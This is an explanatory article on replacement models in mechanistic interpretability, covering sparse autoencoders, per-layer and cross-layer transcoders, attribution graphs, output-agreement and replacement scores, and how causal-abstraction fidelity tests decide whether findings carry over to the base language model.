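# Replacement models as proxies for testing causal hypotheses about features in language models

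## Features, replacement models and interventions

A replacement model is a copy of a language model in which a simpler, more readable approximation replaces part of the original computation. The original is called the base model, and it is the model researchers want to understand. Replacement models are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal steps lead a trained network from an input to an output. Because the base model's parts are hard to read, researchers trace the steps in the copy, form a causal hypothesis, and test it on the base model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes studying the copy "as a proxy for the original model", but warns that the copy may reach its outputs by different mechanisms.

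### The transformer and its residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. A chain of layers then updates the vector at every token position. At the end the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one such pair of layers, at one token position, roughly as follows:

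x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer adds to the vector and never overwrites it, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This sum is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back. An early layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so an early layer can affect a late one directly, without going through the layers in between.

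An MLP layer works on one token position at a time. In the simplest design, it multiplies its input by a matrix, sets negative results to zero (a function called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. The values between the two multiplications are the activations of the layer's neurons. Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, move information from one token position to another. Each head's attention pattern determines where the information comes from, and separate matrices determine what the head copies. In their replacement models, Ameisen and colleagues swap out the base model's MLP layers and keep its attention layers.

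### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting an MLP layer one neuron at a time often fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are no better as units of interpretation, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

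The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to compress five properties into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the two most important properties when all five were present most of the time, but stored extra ones along overlapping directions when each property was rare.

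A small example shows why it helps if properties are rarely present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only one property is present, with strength t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. The property is recovered exactly, even though three properties share two dimensions. But if all three are present with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, so the result is the same vector as for an empty input and no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

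Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two properties can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both properties, although the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, in which a model has one on-off neuron to represent four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron turns on for one property and about 0.7 if it turns on for two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

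### Sparse autoencoders

If the directions overlap but few of them are in use at once, one can try to learn them from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for a single place in the base model. Its input is an activation x, the vector that the base model computes at one layer and one token position, and it works in two steps:

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The code a is much longer than x, and nearly all of its entries are zero. Each entry belongs to one feature, a learned unit of the dictionary. The entry gives the feature's strength, and the matching column of W_dec gives the direction that the feature writes. The vector x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and what it misses is the reconstruction error:

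e = x − x̂

Training minimizes the squared length of e plus a penalty that grows with the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A code has more entries than the vector it represents, so infinitely many codes can represent the same vector, and the penalty narrows them down by favoring sparse ones.

The method scales to large models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructed activations captured at least 65% of the variance. One feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The remaining variance is in the error term e, which has no interpretable parts. The equation x = W_dec a + b_dec + e is exact only because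 e is defined as whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

A good fit also does not show that the features are the directions the network uses. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions and SAEs of matching size. Two common SAE designs captured about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions, a failure that the reconstruction score alone would not have revealed. Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the failure is not inevitable.

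### Transcoders

A transcoder uses the same two formulas as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce that layer's output. Training minimizes the squared length of MLP(x) − TC(x), where TC(x) is the transcoder's output, plus the sparsity penalty. According to Dunefsky and colleagues, SAEs and transcoders differ only in this training objective. This difference matters because a transcoder imitates what a layer computes, whereas an SAE describes what an activation contains. A transcoder's reconstruction error is the part of the layer's output that it fails to produce.

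The difference shows up as soon as one asks how features affect each other. Suppose an SAE feature for Polish surnames sits before an MLP layer and some other SAE feature sits after it. The path between them runs through all the neurons of that layer, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. An experiment on one sentence may show that the Polish-surname feature matters there. It leaves open whether a feature for English surnames would have had the same effect in another sentence. With transcoders in place of the MLP layers, the direct contribution of feature i to a later feature k at the same token position becomes

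(strength of i) × (direction that i writes · direction that k reads)

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input, and only the strength of i varies. This makes a replacement model built from transcoders easy to trace. Shi and colleagues caution that the dot product is a property of the transcoders and describes the base model only as far as the transcoders approximate the real layers.

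Some direct evidence suggests that imitating a layer's computation recovers more than describing its output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder trained on this model had a reconstruction error 3.8 times lower than an SAE trained on the same layer's output, and its directions were about 53% closer to the true vectors by cosine similarity. Results on ordinary language models are mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. The Gemma Scope team, which released a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse across six layers of the 2B model. Shi and colleagues think uneven tuning may explain the disagreement.

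Recent work has also reopened the question of how unreadable neurons are. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These features make up around half of all feature activity in late layers, and well over half in some models. They are also the only features that reliably reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Neurons do worse on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase in its top example text 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. Calling neurons unreadable is therefore too strong for their highest activations in late layers, but still roughly right for weak activations and very specific concepts.

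### Causal hypotheses and the interventions that test them

A causal hypothesis about features has the form "feature A raises feature B, which raises token X". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized the association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas. The replacement model suggested that features for Dallas raise features for Texas, and that the Texas features and features for "capital" together raise features that promote saying "Austin".

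Such a hypothesis implies that lowering A lowers B and X, and that lowering B lowers X, neither of which follows from the features being active together. It also implies that lowering A while holding B fixed leaves X unchanged, unless A affects X by another route. To test these predictions, a researcher has to intervene, that is, set an internal quantity by hand and let the rest of the model run. Most interventions use one of three operations. For an SAE feature j with strength a_j and direction d_j, these operations change the activation x as follows.

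| Operation | What the researcher does | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | removes the feature | x − a_j d_j |
| Steering | pushes along the feature's direction by a chosen amount c | x + c d_j |
| Patching | gives the feature the strength a′_j that it has on another prompt | x + (a′_j − a_j) d_j |

By convention, all three leave the error e in place, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) state explicitly in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Some researchers ablate a feature by setting it to its average strength instead of zero. Steering has the most obvious effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge.

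Patching needs a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measures the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The model runs on "The teacher" with one feature set to the value it has on "The teachers". A large change in the measure means that this feature helps the model make the verb agree with the subject in number.

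Lindsey and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the Dallas prompt, in the base model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect that answer if the model had only memorized "Dallas, Austin", although they think such a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

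Guo and colleagues show that the features that accompany a behavior are not a reliable guide to what an intervention would do. Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical ranking put first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact, but they found the same problem more widely, across four pairs of models and SAEs. Predictions from a regression on natural prompts got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17–35% of cases with a nonzero effect, while predictions from the model's gradient, its local sensitivity to small changes, got it right in 91–97%. Ordinary text shows how the output varies only along the combinations of activations that such text produces, and an intervention usually creates other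 combinations.

### Two questions about the proxy

A researcher who works with a replacement model has two systems to intervene on, and results do not pass freely between them.

Matching outputs cannot establish which results found in the replacement model also hold in the base model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats researcher Chris Olah's point that a transcoder may predict a network's output accurately without using the same internal mechanism. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that a substitute preserves behavior from the stronger claim that it is mechanistically faithful, which requires it to predict the effects of changes it was never fitted to. Causal abstraction formalizes this requirement as a relation between two causal models in which matching interventions lead to matching results.

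Which experiments on the base model can no longer be stated in terms of features? Nobody needs a dictionary to intervene on a base model. One can simply overwrite an activation x with the activation x′ from another prompt. In an SAE's terms the change is

x′ − x = W_dec (a′ − a) + (e′ − e)

The part W_dec (a′ − a) is a list of feature changes, which a person can read and turn into a hypothesis. No feature describes the part e′ − e, but it also changes the base model and can matter a good deal. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small language model, the errors made up only 1–15% of the variance, yet removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model.

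## How replacement models are built and how closely they match outputs

The simplest replacement model is the base model run without the SAE errors, the change that badly disrupted Pythia-70M. Other replacement models add the errors back, replace MLP layers instead of activations, or freeze parts of the computation. Each of these guarantees that some quantities equal the base model's and relies on training to approximate the others. Agreement on a guaranteed quantity is uninformative, so a reported match means little without knowing how much of it depended on training.

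### Splicing in SAEs

In the simplest construction, the researcher picks one or more layers and replaces the activation x there with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ on every run. The weights outside the SAEs and all activations before the first replacement are the same as in the base model. Everything after that point depends on how well the SAE learned to reconstruct x. Using several SAEs adds a problem, because each one after the first receives activations altered by earlier replacements, although it was trained only on unaltered ones.

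Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, separate these two sources of damage in Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs at four layers. In their teacher-forced test, every SAE reads the clean activation from an unmodified run. In their online test, the SAEs act in order within a single run, so errors accumulate. They measure damage as the rise in cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Replacing all four layers online raised cross-entropy by far less than the sum of the rises from replacing each layer separately, especially when few features were active. Testing one replacement at a time is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of several together.

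Adding the error back after each SAE removes the damage, since x̂ + e = x by definition. This holds even for an untrained SAE, because training only affects how x is divided between features and error. If the researcher recomputes e on every input, the copy equals the base model on all inputs, but it only relabels the base model's activations. If the researcher instead records e on one prompt and holds it constant, the two models agree on that prompt but may diverge once something upstream changes, because the features respond to the change while the stored error stays fixed.

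### Replacing the MLP layers

Even with the errors restored, the base model's MLP layers still sit between one SAE's features and the next. Transcoders remove this obstacle by replacing the MLP layers. With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), each MLP layer has its own transcoder. The copy keeps the base model's embeddings, attention weights and normalization, so only the MLP outputs are learned. The dictionaries are wide, with 163,840 features per layer in the Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. This is 160 times the width of the residual stream in the smallest Qwen-3 model they fit transcoders to.

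A PLT describes one layer's work at a time, which makes for long chains when a model repeats the same information at many depths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in the PLT version that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the whole chain collapsed into features at layer 1. A CLT can do this because each of its features reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

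a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of the MLP output y_ℓ. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Each pair of layers has its own decoder matrix, so in a 17-layer CLT, a feature at layer 3 writes 15 directions, one for each layer from 3 to 17, all scaled by the feature's single strength.

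Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

L_reconstruction = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

The reconstruction loss compares the outputs layer by layer, so a CLT cannot achieve a low loss by getting only the final prediction right. In the sparsity loss, i runs over the features of a layer, and λ and c are constants chosen by the researcher. Because tanh levels off at 1, each feature adds at most λ to the loss, however strongly it activates, and the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The factor ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ is the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

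Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. CLTs take more compute to train than PLTs because of their extra decoders. For a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters per feature as a PLT. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor commonly used to train AI models.

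The fit varies a lot with depth. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base that activates exactly ten features in every layer. It left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. They then let the number of active features vary by layer, keeping the total across all 36 layers at 360 per token. More features went to the middle layers, but the average error fell only from 27.64% to 27.07%. Doubling the dictionary size lowered the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for dictionary size continued well beyond the fourfold range they tested, halving the error by enlarging the dictionary alone would require one roughly 76 times as large.

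### The local replacement model

Putting a trained CLT or a full set of PLTs in place of all the MLP layers gives the full replacement model. It runs on any prompt, computes its own attention patterns and has no error terms, so its activations drift away from the base model's as the layers go by. To study one prompt closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model instead. The steps are:

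1. Run the base model on the prompt. Record the input and output of every MLP layer, the attention patterns, and the normalization denominators (the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to control their length).
2. Feed the recorded inputs to the transcoder, which gives the feature strengths and the reconstructions ŷ.
3. At every layer and token position, compute the error e = y − ŷ and store it as a constant.
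4. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's output plus the stored constant.
5. Fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values.

The resulting replacement model matches every activation and logit of the base model on that prompt. The first MLP layer receives the same input as in the base model, so the transcoder outputs ŷ, and adding the constant gives the base model's output, y. The next attention layer then has the same input and attention pattern as in the base model, so its output is also the same. The same reasoning applies to each later layer.

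The match holds even if the transcoder is poor. A transcoder with no active features would give ŷ = 0 and e = y, and the copy would still match perfectly, although the features would explain none of the MLP output. The match is therefore no evidence that the features do what the MLP layers do. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Perturbation experiments can measure how far the local model diverges from the original.

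### Attribution graphs

Steps 4 and 5 also make the local model easy to analyze. With attention patterns and denominators fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold on each feature. An attribution graph shows the resulting effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

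A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

This extends the earlier formula for two transcoder features at one token position, which multiplied strength by a dot product. Here w(s→t) covers every linear route from s to t, through the frozen attention heads as well as the residual stream. If s is a CLT feature, w(s→t) is a sum over all the layers at which s writes before t reads. For example, if s has strength 2 and writes at two such layers, with dot products of 0.5 and 0.3, the edge has weight 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. The weights of all the edges into t add up to t's value before the threshold.

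An error node is a constant, so it has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A path traced backward from the output stops if it reaches an error node, and the graph doesn't show what caused the error. The graph also leaves out how the attention patterns formed. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. With their default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behavior.

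### How often the outputs agree

Output agreement is informative only for the full replacement model, because the local model matches the base model by construction. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts from varied pretraining-style text and kept those where the 18-layer base model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. On these prompts, the full replacement model with their largest CLT had the same top token as the base model 50% of the time. Agreement rose with dictionary size and was lower for PLTs.

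Agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text, which has many tokens that are easy to predict. The same CLT had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 active features per token. Even an error this small can lead to a different top token half of the time, because errors compound over 17 layers and a token that starts with less than 80% of the probability can lose first place after a fairly modest shift. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a higher reconstruction error, 21.7%, even though it had more active features (235).

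### Replacement and completeness scores

A less strict measure is how much of an attribution graph's influence comes from error nodes. To compute it, one takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges so that those entering each node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix M. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on each other node:

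B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Every path traced back from the output ends at either a token embedding or an error. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at embeddings and so passes only through features. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of each node's input that does not come from errors, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output.

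If the share of input from errors is the same at each step, a longer chain has a lower replacement score but the same completeness. In a chain where an embedding feeds a feature and the feature feeds the output, with 20% of the input at each step coming from errors, completeness is 0.8 because every node gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With four steps, it would drop to 0.41, while completeness would stay at 0.8.

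This helps explain a result for the 18-layer model. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness with a CLT (0.80) and with PLTs (0.78), but a much higher replacement score with the CLT (0.61 against 0.37). Alongside a different example, they report average path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for PLTs. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. This rough calculation suggests that the CLT's advantage here comes mostly from shorter paths rather than smaller errors at each step.

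Open CLTs now reach similar or higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhuo and colleagues use the same 100 prompts to compare several ways of training a CLT.

| Base model and dictionary | Source | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
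| 18-layer model, CLT (scores for one prompt) | Ameisen and colleagues | 88 | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT, budget shared across layers | Zhuo and colleagues | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT, ten features per layer | Zhuo and colleagues | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT, JumpReLU | Zhuo and colleagues | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLT | Draye and colleagues | "low sparsity levels" | 20–30% | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

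Only the three Qwen rows share a model and a set of prompts, so comparisons between the other rows are rough at best. Among those three, the JumpReLU version has the worst reconstruction but beats the version with ten features per layer on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its higher scores to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski note the extreme case, in which a graph built from all of a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1 because no error is left. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of active features.

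### When better reconstruction does not mean better outputs

Reconstruction error can be a poor measure of output match because squared error weights each direction of an activation by its variance, while later layers may use only some of those directions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with variances 1 and 9, and the output depends only on the first. A copy that loses the second coordinate leaves 90% of the variance unexplained but still gets every output right, whereas a copy that loses the first leaves only 10% unexplained but loses everything the output depends on.

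Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, set the rest to zero, and multiplied the layer's output by a trained matrix. They compared outputs using the KL divergence, which measures how far the replacement model's next-token probabilities are from the base model's and is zero when they are identical. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons did badly without the trained matrix, with an unexplained variance above 100%. With the matrix, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher reconstruction error. The same pattern held across the other models they tested. They conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behavior.

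The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the matrix on KL divergence as well as reconstruction, whereas transcoders usually train on reconstruction and sparsity alone. Some of the neurons' advantage may therefore come from the training objective rather than from the neurons. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders on both objectives. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the unexplained variance barely changed (0.226 before, 0.23 after) and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Output match can thus improve considerably without a gain in reconstruction or replacement score.

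Residualized SAEs (ReSAEs) show the same split for spliced activations. Because the residual stream carries information forward, ordinary SAEs at several layers learn much of the same information over and over. Poduval and colleagues first fit a linear map plus a constant from the activation h_1 at one chosen layer to the activation h_2 at the next. They then train the second SAE only on what the map fails to predict:

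r = h_2 − (A h_1 + c)

A ReSAE rebuilds h_2 by applying the map to the rebuilt h_1 and adding the SAE's reconstruction of r. On Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (78–86% against 82–90%), but in the teacher-forced test their cross-entropy was always closer to the base model's. With 320 active features per layer, it was 2.398, against 2.260 for the base model. In the online test, ordinary SAEs did better when very few features were active, and ReSAEs did better at 160 and 320 features per layer. Equal numbers of features per layer do not give the two methods quite equal resources, because a ReSAE's reconstruction of a late layer also uses the features of earlier layers.

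Reconstruction can also improve without the graph scores improving. Skip transcoders add a linear connection from a layer's input to its output, alongside the sparse features. According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, this lowers the reconstruction error of PLTs at the same sparsity but generally also lowers the replacement score, perhaps because the connection passes earlier errors along. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared graphs built from SAEs with error nodes on 300 conversations. A nested SAE design scored highest on both replacement and completeness, although its error per token was slightly larger than a standard SAE's (0.167 against 0.162). This gap is too small to be strong evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the other results.

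### Why 98.7% and 50% are not comparable

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study how Qwen-3 models store and use facts about a user. They find that a replacement model of the 0.6B version, built from PLTs, has the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time. This is nearly twice the rate that Ameisen and colleagues report for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, but the two tests are too different to show that the PLTs work better.

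Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks, so their figure corresponds to 148 of 150 prompts. They checked one position per prompt, right after the fixed opening of a structured record. In one task, the model only has to choose among four words at that position: add, update, delete or none. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and excluded every token that the base model predicted with at least 80% confidence. Templates that allow only a few answers tend to produce the confident predictions that this filter removes.

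It is also unclear which replacement model the 98.7% describes. Mao and colleagues build their circuits from local replacement models, with errors added back, and do not say whether they removed the errors for the agreement test. They report a KL divergence of 0.0004 for the 0.6B model, roughly 800 times smaller than the 0.33 of the GPT-2 transcoders before fine-tuning. Easy prompts may explain part of that difference, but restored errors would also produce a value near zero, because the two models would then differ only by numerical rounding. Mao and colleagues use the 98.7% to argue that poor transcoders cannot be why they found no working circuits for storing and recalling facts in the 0.6B model. If the errors were still in place, the agreement would have been close to perfect with any transcoder, so poor transcoders could still be the reason.

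## The condition a replacement model must meet

A replacement model can match the base model's outputs but compute them differently. Georg Lange, who has studied how cross-layer transcoders fail, illustrates this with two circuits that multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn in school. Comparing their outputs would never distinguish them. A hypothesis such as "Dallas raises Texas, which raises Austin" is about the steps in between, so it carries over to the base model only if the replacement and base models also agree after someone changes one of those steps.

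### The condition in words and symbols

The theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat a neural network as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention overrides some of the rules. One causal model is a faithful description of another if two procedures always give the same result. For a replacement model, the procedures are:

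1. Set a feature in the replacement model to a chosen strength, run the rest of the replacement model, and record its features and output.
2. Make the corresponding change in the base model, run the rest of the base model, and read off the features and output from its activations.

In symbols, for every prompt p and every intervention i in a chosen set,

Rep(p, i) = τ(Base(p, ω(i)))

Rep(p, i) stands for all the values in the replacement model when it runs on p under intervention i, and Base(p, ω(i)) stands for all the values in the base model when it runs on p under the matching change ω(i). The intervention map ω converts a feature intervention into a change to the base model's activations. The state map τ converts the base model's activations back into features, usually by running the dictionary's encoder on them.

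Suppose i sets the Texas features to zero on the Dallas prompt. Then ω(i) changes the base model's activations by subtracting the vectors that those features write, and τ measures how active the "say Austin" features are on the resulting activations. The condition holds for i if every feature, including these, is as active as it is in the replacement model under i.

Researchers must specify both maps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) stresses that the form of ω depends on the method and is part of what the test evaluates. For an SAE feature, the obvious choice is to add or subtract the feature's direction at one site. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so several choices are possible. Geiger and colleagues define ω in the opposite direction, from the base model to the simpler model. They leave it undefined for any base-model intervention without a counterpart in the simpler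 model, so the condition doesn't cover those interventions.

The condition can hold exactly in small systems. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and determines whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They compared it with an algorithm that checks whether the shapes in each pair are equal and then compares the two answers. In both the network and the algorithm, they replaced one or both of these intermediate answers with those from runs on other inputs, and the results matched every time. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose an input and a source for each of the two answers. Nobody can check a language model this exhaustively, since its features have continuous strengths and its prompts are practically unlimited.

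*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) and *Parasite Features* (2026) both raise the separate question of whether meeting the condition is enough to establish a mechanism.

### A chain and a fork

A model with four numbers is enough to show how the condition can fail. The base model computes

a = x, b = a, y = b

and the replacement model computes

a = x, b = x, y = b

The base model is a chain, in which x determines a, a determines b, and b determines y. The replacement model is a fork, in which x determines a and b separately and a has no effect. In both models, a, b and y equal x on every input. The replacement model therefore has the right output and no reconstruction error at any step.

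With x = 2, interventions give the following results. Both maps are trivial here because the two models' variables have the same names and values.

| Intervention | Base model (a, b, y) | Replacement model (a, b, y) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Set a to 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Set b to 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Set a to 0 and b to 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 |

The models disagree only when someone changes a and leaves b free to respond. The claim "b raises y" is true of both models, so a researcher who tested it on the replacement model would reach the right conclusion about the base model. But "a raises b" is true only of the base model, so a researcher who tested it on the replacement model would wrongly conclude that a has no effect.

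In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a set of hypotheses an equivalence class if the available tests cannot tell them apart. They compare it to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. As long as researchers vary only x and b, the chain and the fork are in the same equivalence class, and more data of the same kind will not separate them.

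This failure is a practical concern for CLTs, whose features can skip layers. On the Copenhagen prompt, Ameisen and colleagues observed that Copenhagen features in the PLT graph activate a Denmark feature, and that features for the two places then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. If the base model has them, the CLT is unfaithful on this point. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true circuit is known.

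### Which interventions, which outcomes, and how closely

Because the fork is right about b and wrong about a, it makes little sense to call a replacement model valid without naming the interventions. A score has the same limitation. Asiaee defines fidelity as

F = 1 − average of d(output of base model under ω(i), output of replacement model under i)

where d is a measure of disagreement between 0 and 1. The average runs over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and changing either one changes the claim.

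The chain and the fork show how much fidelity depends on the choice of tests. Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each test copies either a or b from a run on a second input, drawn in the same way. Let d be 1 if the two models give different values of y and 0 otherwise. Copying b never makes the models disagree, but copying a does whenever the two inputs differ, which is half of the time. If half of the tests copy a, fidelity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If only a tenth do, fidelity is 0.95 for the same two models. If the second input is always the same as the first, fidelity is 1, because copying a value from an identical run changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues note that, in general, the share of matching outputs under copied values reduces to ordinary output accuracy when the values come from the same input.

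The sampling also has to match the chosen distribution, or the average has to be corrected. Suppose the claim assumes that a tenth of the tests copy a, but the researcher notices the failures and copies a in half of the tests to study them. The raw average would fall to 0.75. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each test by its intended probability divided by its actual one, here 0.2 for tests on a and 1.8 for tests on b. The weighted rate of disagreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the fidelity is again 0.95.

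Asiaee also gives a simple bound on the number of tests needed. With n independent tests fixed in advance, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, the bound requires about 740 tests for a margin of 0.05 and about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01. It does not hold if a researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. For that case, Asiaee uses intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks. Asiaee reports that intervals adapted to the observed variance cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with simpler ones.

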